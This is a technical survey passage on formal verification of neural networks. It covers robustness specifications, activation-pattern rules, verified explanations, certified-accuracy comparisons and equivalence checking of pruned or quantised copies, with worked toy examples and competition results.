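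The language also has a precise definition for the first time. Different verifiers had accepted incompatible variants of the old version. Roy and colleagues wrote the new definition in Agda, which checks its consistency. They kept it separate from the network file format, which still has no formal meaning and changes regularly. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, although tools fell back on the old version for anything they didn't recognise.

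### Are small changes worth proving anything about?

Many researchers object that robustness to small pixel changes isn't the kind of safety people need. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) address this objection in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, where "ℓp" stands for a family of distance measures that includes the one used to limit the change to each pixel. The usual region of allowed changes is too small, because a real attacker doesn't have to keep changes invisible. Researchers have fooled face recognition with patterned eyeglasses and made a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit by sticking patches on it. The region also gives the attacker too much power, because using all of it would require control over every number that enters the network. Mangal and colleagues concede that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and that few use certified defences.

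Defenders of small regions consider them a minimum requirement. They argue that if invisible noise changes a label, the network relies on something that no person would accept as a reason for the answer. They also argue that the methods carry over to other regions, such as rotations, where a verifier bounds the angle instead of the pixels.

They also argue that it would be worse to define the region as "all pictures that look similar" and train a second network to judge similarity. An attacker might find a picture that fools both networks at once, and the proof would then depend on an unreliable judgement.

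These arguments justify small-region robustness as a test that a good classifier should pass. A classifier that passes may still misread a stop sign with a sticker on it, so passing isn't enough to show that a classifier is good.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. They measured the distances between MNIST images of the same digit and found that even the closest pair differed at some pixel by far more than 0.05, the largest radius used for these images in the 2021 competition. Regions of this size around the training images therefore contained none of the test images. An engineer could prove robustness around all 60,000 training images and still have no proof about a new handwritten digit.

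Mangal and colleagues have two answers to this, although they don't address Geng and colleagues directly. The first is to use certified accuracy on a random sample of new images to estimate how the classifier will do on future ones. They prove that no attacker limited to radius ε can push the classifier's expected accuracy below its expected certified accuracy, assuming that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that no change within ε alters an image's true label. The second is to run the verifier on each new input as it arrives and reject the input if the proof fails. This checks a region around each input, but the verifier has to work as quickly as inputs arrive.

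### Reading rules off a network

A program can analyze a trained network to find a condition under which the network always gives a certain answer, rather than starting from a region chosen in advance. Researchers often describe the aim as finding interpretable specifications. A useful test is whether someone who knows the subject can tell if a specification is right by reading it, without running the network.

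Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) introduced such a method in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. They build conditions from which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. Their running example has two inputs, four ReLUs and two labels, A and B:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)            h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h3 = ReLU(0.5·h1 − 0.2·h2)    h4 = ReLU(−0.5·h1 + 0.1·h2)
score of A = h3 − h4          score of B = h4 − h3
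```

To find a rule for label A, the program runs the network on some inputs and records the states of the two neurons in the first layer.

| Input | h1 | h2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | active | inactive | A |
| (1, −1) | active | inactive | A |
| (1, 0) | active | active | A |
| (4, 3) | active | active | B |
| (0, 1) | inactive | active | B |

A standard learning algorithm then builds a decision tree, which sorts the inputs by checking one neuron at a time. The tree shows that A had the higher score whenever h1 was active and h2 inactive. Two inputs are weak evidence for this rule, so the next step is to prove it.

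If h1 is active, it equals x1 − x2, which is positive. If h2 is inactive, it is 0. So h3 is 0.5·(x1 − x2), which is also positive, and h4 is 0. A's score exceeds B's by 2·h3, or x1 − x2, so the rule holds for every input that follows the pattern.

Both conditions are necessary. Without the condition on h2, the rule would include (4, 3), where B wins. Without the condition on h1, it would include (−1, 0), where both scores are 0.

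In terms of the inputs, the rule is that A wins whenever x1 is greater than x2 and x1 + x2 is at most 0. A person can read these conditions, and they describe an infinite wedge that contains (0, −1), (0, −1000) and every point between them. Local robustness around (1, −1) holds only for radii below 1, so it covers a much smaller region, which does not include (0, −5).

An ordinary verifier can do the proof because the pattern only adds linear conditions. VNN-LIB 2.0 can now express it directly. Apart from a line with the version number, the specification would be

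```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-hidden H float32 [2] layer1)
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(assert (> H[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= H[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

where `layer1` is the name of the first layer's output in the network file. As before, the conditions describe a counterexample.

Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to one of the ACAS Xu networks, using 384,221 inputs with known labels. A pattern in the fifth of its six hidden layers matched 109,417 of these inputs, all with the advisory "clear of conflict". The verifier Reluplex could not at first prove that the pattern guarantees this advisory, so the program added conditions on more neurons until the proof succeeded. In a related proof, the strengthened pattern fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, which is too many for a person to interpret.

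Fixing the state of every neuron up to a given layer produces more readable rules, because the matching inputs then form a single flat-sided region, like the wedge. But these rules cover fewer inputs. Gopinath and colleagues proved 3,600 of them, at about a minute each, from only 5,532 of the inputs, so each rule covered one or two inputs on average.

To make the rules easier to read, they used linear programming to find a box inside each region. One box gives "clear of conflict" when

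- the intruder is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away
- its direction is between about 96 and 144 degrees
- its heading is about −162 degrees
- one's own speed is between 414.3 and 506.86 feet per second
- the intruder's speed is 300 feet per second.

An aviation expert can understand and judge this rule. It is also very narrow, since it fixes the heading and the intruder's speed at single values.

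### Activation patterns as definitions

Geng and colleagues extended the idea in 2022 from one layer to the whole network, and from small groups of inputs to whole classes. Their neural activation pattern lists some neurons that must be active and others that must be inactive. A program finds the pattern for a digit as follows:

1. Run the network on every training image of that digit.
2. Put a neuron on the active list if it was active for at least a share δ of the images.
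3. Put it on the inactive list if it was inactive for at least a share δ.
4. Ignore all other neurons.

Lowering δ makes the pattern stricter, because more neurons qualify for the lists and an image has to match all of them. The table shows the effect, using values calculated from the counts that Geng and colleagues give for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
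|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network labels every possible image that follows the pattern for the digit 1 as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit (84%), while regions around the training images cover none. Geng and colleagues describe the pattern as a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. Marabou also proved that no image can follow the patterns of two different digits. Both proofs fail with δ = 1 because the patterns are too loose.

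These proofs are feasible partly because the pattern fixes the states of some neurons in advance, so the verifier has less splitting to do. The patterns for δ = 0.99 fix the states of around 700 of the network's 1,024 hidden neurons.

Patterns with so many neurons contain conditions that the proof doesn't need, and Geng and colleagues removed them in the 2024 study. Their simplest algorithm drops one neuron at a time, uses Marabou to check whether the proof still works, and puts the neuron back if it doesn't. For the digit 0, this took 751 calls to the verifier and reduced the pattern from 751 neurons to 480. The share of test images of 0 that follow the pattern rose from 71.5% to 98.8%. A faster version, which drops random groups of neurons at once, took 33 calls and produced a pattern with 532 neurons that covers 93.0% of those images.

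The reduced pattern may still be longer than necessary because the algorithm also keeps a neuron when the verifier times out. Geng and colleagues also accept patterns that Marabou can prove only within a given radius of a reference image. The coverage figures count the images that follow a pattern, so they may overstate how many images a proof covers.

The method also worked on a smaller medical problem. A network with four layers of 32 neurons classified breast tumours with 95.6% accuracy. Removing unnecessary neurons reduced the pattern for one label from 102 neurons to 31 and raised its coverage of the test data from 81.4% to 95.3%.

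Activation patterns can also fit the irregular shape of a class better than boxes. For one slice of ACAS Xu, Geng and colleagues measured how much each specification covered of the region where the network advises a weak left turn. Boxes around three reference points covered 4.2%, a pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.4%, and a version with fewer neurons covered 32.4%, which still left two thirds of the region without a proof.

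Restricting a specification to a pattern can make a label provable by leaving out adversarial examples, but those examples still exist and the network is no more robust. In the 2022 study, Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images that all had adversarial examples within a radius of 0.05. When they restricted the regions to images that follow the right digit's pattern, with δ = 0.99, they could prove the label for all seven at that radius and for six at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, similar restrictions gave proofs for three of seven images at a radius of 0.12, but only with δ lowered to 0.9 and only against one wrong label per image.

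A list of 480 neurons is exact, and a machine can check it, but it isn't interpretable to a person, because nobody can look at it and decide whether it describes a zero. Geng and colleagues expect shorter patterns to be easier to translate into readable rules, and leave that translation to future work.

### Explanations that fix the answer

A verified explanation describes one decision instead of a whole class. It is a set of input features whose current values guarantee the network's answer, whatever the other features are. The linear example from the start of this report had the margin 2x1 − x2, and its answer at (0.6, 0.4) is A. Suppose both inputs can range from 0 to 1. If x1 stays at 0.6, the margin is at least 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the answer is A whatever x2 is. If only x2 stays fixed, x1 could fall to 0 and the answer would change. The explanation is therefore "x1 = 0.6".

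For a larger network, a program starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a verifier checks whether the freed features could change the answer. If they could, or if the check is inconclusive, the program fixes the latest feature again. The result depends on the order, so it may not be the shortest explanation, and an image of 784 pixels can need 784 calls to the verifier. *FAME*, mentioned earlier, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) are part of this line of work. The latter uses simplified versions of the network and refines them as needed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to the network's internal parts instead of its inputs, to find circuits (the parts responsible for a behaviour) with provable guarantees.

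Kwiatkowska and Zhang contrast verified explanations with the more common heat maps, which colour each pixel by its estimated influence on the answer. Heat maps are quick to compute, but a small change to the picture can alter them, and they lack the guarantee that a proof gives a verified explanation. However, a verified explanation can be a scattered set of pixels, which may not mean much to a person.

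Explanations are easier to read when the features have names. In one explanation that Gopinath and colleagues found for ACAS Xu, the advisory was "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft, as long as the distance was 48,608 feet and the two angles were about −180 and −162 degrees.

### Working backwards from an answer

A verifier normally starts with an input region and bounds the outputs. A preimage method starts with a set of outputs, such as all scores for which A wins, and searches for the inputs that produce them. In the four-neuron example from Gopinath and colleagues, A wins exactly when x2 is less than both x1 and 3·x1/7. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, A wins in 3/7 of the square, or about 43%. The wedge found earlier covers 25% of the square, so it contains a little over half of the inputs for which A wins.

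For larger networks, it is usually infeasible to compute the exact set of inputs that give a chosen answer, because the set can consist of one piece for each combination of neuron states. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's example, a network with four hidden neurons already produces 16 pieces. Researchers therefore compute approximations, either from inside, which contain only inputs that give the chosen answer (like the wedge), or from outside, which contain all of those inputs and possibly others. In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification*, Dathathri (2020) computes both kinds layer by layer, as compact logical formulas.

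An engineer needs an approximation from inside to know where a controller is certain to brake, and one from outside to be sure of finding every situation in which it might accelerate towards an obstacle.

Preimages can also be used to prove quantitative statements. For example, the wedge proves that A wins on at least 25% of the square. This is useful when a property doesn't hold everywhere and the engineer wants to know how often it fails. But the percentage measures volume, and inputs in practice may be concentrated in a small part of the space.

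### Can a learned specification show that a network is right?

A specification learned from a network describes what the network does. Proving the specification can't show that the behaviour is right, because a faulty network also has provable patterns. Gopinath and colleagues found one when they applied their method to an image of a 1 that a network had labelled 2. The method returned a box of similar images, all with the same wrong label. They present this as a debugging aid, and it is a good one, but it could also be mistaken for a specification of the digit 2.

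A learned rule can also be uninformative. In the four-neuron example, the rule that A wins exactly when h3 is active is true, provable and covers every case, but it only restates the network's output, because the scores depend only on h3 and h4. Gopinath and colleagues warn against choosing a layer too close to the output for this reason. The patterns of Geng and colleagues include neurons in the last hidden layer, so part of what Marabou proves about them may also only restate the output.

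Something outside the network, such as a person, therefore has to judge the rule. Mangal and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels pictures "dog" because they contain a tennis ball. "A tennis ball means dog" would be a true rule about that network, but anyone who read it would reject it. For ACAS Xu, experts on the system confirmed that rules found by Gopinath and colleagues were valid and previously unknown. This is encouraging but weak evidence that people can judge rules, because the study gives a few examples of confirmed rules and does not measure how often experts would notice a wrong one. The rules also had at most five named quantities, and few people could judge rules about 784 pixels or 480 neurons.

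Another check uses held-out data. If images that weren't used to find a pattern follow it and have the right label, the pattern probably reflects a real feature of that class. With δ = 0.99, 7,839 MNIST test images followed some digit's pattern, and only 24 (0.3%) had a different label. Geng and colleagues show examples of such mismatches that would also confuse a person. But test images usually come from the same source as the training images. If neither set contains a stop sign with a sticker, this check can't show how the network treats one.

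A pattern can also serve as a runtime monitor, which accepts the network's answer only if the input follows the pattern for that answer. On MNIST, such a monitor would have rejected about 22% of the test images. Geng and colleagues tested a related idea on VGG-19, a photograph classifier that was too large for them to verify. They generated 100 adversarial examples for each selected image with each of two standard attacks, and none followed the pattern of the image's original class. However, the attacks weren't designed to produce examples that follow the pattern, so this is a failed search of the kind discussed earlier. A monitor's task is also harder, because the original class is unknown at runtime and the monitor has to check the pattern for the label that the network gives.

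The circularity disappears when a learned rule is only a step in proving a requirement that people wrote independently. Gopinath and colleagues did this for three ACAS Xu requirements, each of which calls for "clear of conflict" in a stated range of situations. For one of them, they first proved that a particular pattern in the fifth layer always leads to the right advisory, and then that every situation in the range leads to that pattern. The two proofs together took 7 minutes, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof. For another, Reluplex had timed out after 12 hours. When they used patterns to split the problem into parts that ran in parallel, the longest part took 2 hours and 10 minutes. The patterns didn't have to be meaningful to people, because the engineers' requirement defined what was right.

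## Comparing networks by what can be proved about them

Engineers usually have more than one network to verify because they train several, choose one, and later shrink or retrain it. To choose, they need to know which network is more robust. After a change, they need to know whether the new version still behaves like the old one. These questions need separate answers because two classifiers with the same certified accuracy can disagree on many images. Agreement on every image doesn't establish robustness either, since the two classifiers would also share every adversarial example.

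### AI2's comparison of three defences

In 2018, Gehr and colleagues used AI2 to compare three ways of training a network to resist attack. They trained one convolutional digit classifier with each defence, which gave them four networks with the same layout, including the undefended original. All three defences target the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient at the original image x to compute a direction ρ, then tries the image x + ε·ρ. This attack takes a single step, while PGD takes many.

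The first defence adds the loss under this attack to the training loss. The second does the same with attacks computed on other networks. The third trains on images produced by projected gradient descent (PGD).

For each of 20 random images, Gehr and colleagues ran a six-step binary search for the largest step size δ at which AI2 could prove that the label stays the same along the whole line from x to x + δ·ρ.

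| Training | Average proved step size |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.026 |
| One-step attack on the same network | 0.031 |
| Attacks computed on other networks | 0.042 |
| PGD | 0.209 |

The network trained with PGD had the largest proved bound on all 20 images. Gehr and colleagues concluded that the other two defences increase a network's provable robustness only slightly.

The PGD-trained network is probably the most robust in the table. The exact distances that Reluplex measured on another small digit classifier, described earlier, also rose after adversarial training, by a factor of 4.2. But the eightfold increase in the table, from 0.026 to 0.209, does not measure how much more robust the network became.

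One reason is that the direction ρ comes from each network's own gradient, so AI2 tested the four networks on four different lines. Each line also covers only one attack. In the earlier one-input example, where PGD moved the wrong way, the label stays the same for every step below 0.5 in the gradient's direction, but the nearest counterexamples are only about 0.167 away in the opposite direction.

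A small bound may also come from a loose analysis of a robust network. On a poster about AI2, Gehr and colleagues wrote that the defences produce networks that differ in how "amenable" they are to verification, which describes the result more accurately. Take two networks with one input x, and let t = x − 1:

- margin of the first = x
- margin of the second = 1 − 2t + 3·ReLU(t) − 3·ReLU(−t)

Both formulas compute the same function (at x = 1.5, for example, the second gives 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5), so around x = 1 both networks are safe for every radius ε below 1. Intervals prove this for the first network. For the second, they combine the worst value of every term and give a lower limit of 1 − 5ε, so the proof fails from ε = 0.2. Zonotopes do better but fail from ε = 0.4. Ranked by proved bounds, the first network would look far more robust than the second.

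The small differences in AI2's comparison may also be too fine for its binary search to resolve. If the search began with the range from 0 to 1, six steps would locate each bound only to within about 0.016, which is three times the gap between 0.026 and 0.031.

### Certified accuracy with unfinished proofs

Certified accuracy tests every network the same way, over a full region around each image instead of a line. It still depends on how many proofs the verifier can finish, so the last column of the table adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy to give an upper limit. The certifiably trained networks from Ladner and colleagues come in a standard and a wide version.

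| Images and radius | Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
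| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so these results don't show which network is more robust. At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher, but the wide network could still be more robust. If the same share of unfinished images is robust in both networks, the wide network is more robust when that share exceeds about 74%.

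The standard network is probably ahead at 8/255. The wide network could overtake it only if at least 90 of its 132 unfinished images were robust and no more than 42 of the standard network's 134 were. A share of about 30% measured on 10,000 images also has a standard error of nearly half a percentage point, so gaps this small might disappear on new images.

The competition's benchmark on certified training shows how much the choice of verifier matters. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built it from the same six networks. For each network, he chose ten robustness properties by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them: two had taken under 10 seconds, two 10 to 100 seconds, three 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three had timed out. The competition's time limit averaged six minutes per property.

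| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |

Every row covers the same networks and properties, but the number of proofs ranges from 0 to 27. The selection of properties put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because it had already failed to settle 18 of the 60.

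SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples using only PGD, refuted as many properties as α,β-CROWN. This hints that most of the unsettled properties are true, in which case the wide network may really be more robust at 2/255. However, sixty properties are too few to rely on, and an attack can miss counterexamples.

Another competition benchmark was designed to compare training methods. Its nine networks each have seven layers of 250 neurons. They were trained on three sets of images, using ordinary training, interval-based training or a method that trains on sets of inputs. With an average time limit of 30 seconds, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 25 of the benchmark's 180 properties and refuted 127. The published totals combine the three training methods, so they don't show which method's networks had the most properties proved.

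A fair comparison must use the same test images, region shape and radius, verifier and settings, time limit and hardware for each network. It should list timeouts separately from counterexamples, because a better verifier can reduce timeouts, but reducing counterexamples requires a better network. It should also include accuracy on unaltered images. At 2/255, the wide network is almost two percentage points more accurate on these images, which might matter more to a user than an undecided difference in robustness.

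Some users need a network that is easy to verify. A product that rejects every input whose proof fails, as Mangal and colleagues suggest, will reject robust but unprovable images along with the vulnerable ones. The right measure for that product is certified accuracy under its own verifier and time limit, which makes the standard network the better choice. The ranges are the only way to tell which network would resist attackers better.

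### Equivalence within a tolerance

Companies often shrink a network before putting it in a product. *SimCert* (2026), a paper on certifying compressed networks, describes two common ways to do this. Quantisation stores the network's numbers with fewer bits, and pruning removes parts the network doesn't need for its accuracy. Both usually change the outputs slightly, so it makes no sense to demand that the compressed network's outputs exactly match the original's.

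Two networks f and g are equivalent within a tolerance τ on an input region X if, for every x in X, each output of g is within τ of the same output of f. For a classifier, it matters more whether the label stays the same. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) connects the two with a simple lemma: if every score changes by at most τ, the margin between the top two scores changes by at most 2τ, since at worst the highest score falls by τ and the second highest rises by τ.

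In the linear example from the start of this report, the margin stayed at or above 0.2 when each input changed by up to 0.2 from (0.6, 0.4). If a copy of the network keeps each of its scores within 0.09 of the original's throughout that region, its margin is at least 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.02. The copy therefore gives the same label throughout the region, and nobody has to verify its robustness there separately.

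The same argument works in the other direction. A pruned network may be easier to verify than the original, and if its margin stays above 2τ, the original is robust too. But τ has to bound the difference between the two networks for every input in the region, so the verifier has to prove that bound first. Measuring the largest difference on a sample of images gives only a lower limit for τ, just as a failed attack doesn't prove robustness.

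### Bounding the difference neuron by neuron

The obvious way to compare two networks is to bound each one's output and subtract. This fails even when both bounds are perfect. The toy network used earlier to explain verification methods computes

x7 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

for inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose that quantisation changes a single weight from 1 to 0.9, so the copy computes

x7′ = ReLU(x1 + 0.9·x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

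The exact range of x7 is 0 to 2, and the exact range of x7′ is 0 to 2.1. From these ranges alone, the difference x7′ − x7 could be anything from −2 to 2.1. The ranges don't account for both networks receiving the same input.

A verifier can keep that fact by following the difference itself through the layers:

1. Before the ReLUs, the first neuron of the copy differs from the first neuron of the original by −0.1·x2, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The second neurons are identical.
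2. A ReLU can shrink a difference but can't enlarge it or reverse its sign. After the ReLUs, the first neurons still differ by at most 0.1.
3. The output adds up the two neurons, so x7′ − x7 lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

These limits are exact. The input (1, −1) gives a difference of 0.1, and (1, 1) gives −0.1.

When the weights of a later layer change as well, the verifier also needs ordinary bounds on the original neurons. If a layer's weights change from W to W′, the difference after the affine map is

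W′·(difference from the previous layer) + (W′ − W)·(values in the original network),

plus any change in the biases. Suppose the copy also multiplies its first neuron by 0.95 before adding. The first term then lies between −0.095 and 0.095. The original neuron lies between 0 and 2, so the second term, −0.05 times that neuron, lies between −0.1 and 0. The outputs differ by at most 0.195.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "differential verification" for comparing two networks on the same input. Paulsen and colleagues introduced an early tool for this, ReluDiff, in 2020, and later tools such as NeuroDiff refined the bounds.

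### Pruned, quantised and retrained copies

Differential verification works best when every neuron in one network has a close counterpart in the other. Quantised copies usually meet this condition. *SimCert* notes that most quantisation methods leave the network's layout unchanged, so existing differential tools can handle the resulting copies.

Pruning can cause larger differences. If it removes a weight of 0.05 on an input between −1 and 1, the neuron changes by at most 0.05. But if it removes the weight on x2 from the first neuron of the toy network, the original and pruned neurons differ by −x2, and the output can change by as much as 1. A better analysis would not reduce this bound, because the two networks' outputs do differ by that much on some inputs.

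If pruning removes a whole neuron, a verifier can treat the missing neuron as one that always outputs 0. Networks whose layers don't correspond at all are harder to compare. *SimCert* offers a probabilistic guarantee of similar behaviour instead of a proof, so rare exceptions remain possible.

Whether comparing neurons position by position works for a retrained network depends on how it was retrained. A short round of further training usually changes the weights only a little and leaves each neuron with its old role, but training again from a different random start does not. Suppose the second network has the same two neurons as the toy network but in the opposite order. The outputs are identical for every input, yet the neurons in the first position differ by −2·x2, and those in the second by 2·x2. Bounding these differences separately and adding the bounds puts the output difference between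 −4 and 4, a wider range than subtracting the exact output ranges gives. Matching the neurons first would solve the problem here, but two independently trained networks may have no such match.

Engineers may also rewrite the code that runs a network, for example to make it faster, without meaning to change the function it computes. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) introduces Emerge, a tool that checks whether the original and rewritten programs are equivalent. It puts both programs into one graph, whose nodes are inputs and operations such as multiplication. It then applies rewrite rules, such as replacing a·b + a·c with a·(b + c), and groups the nodes that must have equal values. If the two outputs end up in the same group, the programs compute the same function.

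This kind of proof doesn't need to bound any neuron's output, so it avoids the loose bounds that make large networks hard to verify. But it can't compare a network with a pruned or quantised copy, because the copy computes a different function and rewrite rules can only prove that two programs compute the same one. Some rules, including the example above, hold only in exact arithmetic, so two programs proved equal may still round differently.

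### Reusing an old proof

When a network changes slightly, much of the work in its old proof may still be useful. One option is to combine the old result with a bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs. Branch and bound proved that x7 never exceeds 2 in the original toy network. The output of the copy with the weight of 0.9 differs by at most 0.1, so it never exceeds 2.1, which proves the earlier property that the output stays below 2.5.

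The other option is to reuse the cases. The original proof split the problem on the signs of the two neurons, and the same three cases work for the copy:

- If the first neuron is inactive, the output is at most 2.
- If only the first neuron is active, the output is x1 + 0.9·x2, which is at most 1.9.
- If both are active, the output is 2·x1 − 0.1·x2, which is at most 2.1.

The verifier has to recompute every bound but doesn't have to search for good splits again. Even the proof certificate for the last case still works for the copy. Adding the copy's equations with every multiplier equal to 1 gives 2·x1 − 0.1·x2 − x7′ = 0. A counterexample would need x7′ ≥ 2.5, which would make the left side at most −0.4.

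Reusing old cases is safe as long as the verifier checks each one again. If they no longer fit, the verifier takes longer but doesn't accept a false proof.

*MUC-G4* (2025) applies this idea to compressed networks. It keeps unsatisfiable cores from the original proof and tries them on the compressed network. Each core is a small set of conditions that was enough to rule out a counterexample in the original network. In the first case above, for example, the core needs only the sign of the first neuron. A relatively high share of the cores remained valid for quantised networks, which suggests that most ReLUs kept their state. The cores were less useful for pruned networks, where the search took more computation.

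*MUC-G4* reports that the method's overall speed was not always satisfactory, largely because it relied on a conventional linear-programming solver. A faster verifier could replace the solver. It is also unclear how much time reuse would save with a verifier like α,β-CROWN, which processes cases so quickly that skipping a few thousand of them saves less.

### One network on two inputs

The same bounds on differences can compare one network's outputs on two inputs. Fukuda and colleagues study global robustness, which requires that a chosen output differ by at most δ whenever two inputs in a region differ by at most ε in each number. A cruise controller should have this property, for example, so that similar situations never lead to very different accelerations.

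The verifier SABRE extends an earlier tool, RaVeN, which bounds the difference between the two runs at every neuron but never splits the problem into cases. If a ReLU's inputs in the two runs differ by d, where d is between −1 and 1, its outputs differ by an amount between 0 and d. RaVeN's straight-line bounds can't match this range exactly. At d = 0, they allow an output difference from −0.5 to 0.5, although the true difference is 0.

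SABRE splits on the sign of d. In each half, straight lines fit the shape exactly, and at d = 0 they allow only 0. In a small example, splitting on the sign of a difference tightened the limits on the output difference to between −0.067 and 0.15, compared with −0.15 to 0.15 when splitting on the sign of the neuron itself.

This kind of splitting isn't complete. Even when the sign of d is known, the output difference can be anything between 0 and d, depending on whether the neuron is active in each run. SABRE can therefore split on every difference and still return "unknown".

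Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. The last two columns count problems that RaVeN could not solve. The final column gives the better result from two methods that split on single neurons.

| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting on single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
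| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

Together, RaVeN and SABRE solved 319 problems, or 39%. SABRE added 204 problems, but only 116 when it randomly chose which differences to split.

On CIFAR-10, splitting on single neurons worked better overall. It solved 16 problems to SABRE's 5 when the two images could differ by at most 1/256 per pixel value, but 4 to SABRE's 8 at 3/256. Fukuda and colleagues explain that the CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable neurons, and that splitting on a difference helps little when the difference is already small.

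These networks have at most about 9,500 neurons. The image results are also "global" only in a limited sense, because both images had to lie within a small distance of one reference image (at most 12/256 per pixel value for the digits and CIFAR-10). The ACAS Xu regions came from the original benchmark's operating ranges and were much wider in practical terms.

The 2026 competition's extended track included two new ACAS Xu benchmarks, "isomorphic" and "monotonic", which are available only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues have not yet published descriptions of them. The names suggest that the first compares networks with the same layout but different weights, and that the second checks whether an output only rises, or only falls, as some input rises.

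| Verifier | Isomorphic: proved | Isomorphic: refuted | Monotonic: proved | Monotonic: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 0 | 47 |

Each benchmark has 50 problems. α,β-CROWN solved all the isomorphic ones under time limits that averaged about 100 seconds, so general-purpose verifiers can already handle some properties of this kind on small networks. Every monotonic property was false, so that benchmark tested only whether tools could find counterexamples. A fifth tool, NNV, also refuted all 50.

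Monotonicity can be proved for other networks. A benchmark of networks for computer systems includes some that estimate how many records a database query will return. These networks should give a larger estimate for a larger input. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the benchmark, some of which concern monotonicity and others the size of the error.

### What a proof of equivalence leaves open

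A proof of equivalence can show that a copy behaves like the original network, but not that the original behaves correctly. The ACAS Xu prototypes that steered aircraft into collisions in Bak and Tran's analysis would still do so after a perfect conversion to another format. Similarly, if a supplier hid a backdoor in a network, an equivalent copy would contain it too.

A copy whose scores are within 0.01 of the original's may still choose a different advisory whenever the two best scores are less than 0.02 apart. In a closed loop, two controllers that are equivalent within a small tolerance can therefore steer an aircraft along different paths, so a safety proof for one doesn't automatically cover the other.

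Equivalence is sometimes the wrong goal. An engineer who retrains a network to remove a fault wants it to behave differently where it was wrong and the same everywhere else. This requires two specifications. The first requires the new network to stay close to the old one wherever the old one was acceptable. The second defines the correct behaviour for the remaining cases without referring to the old network.
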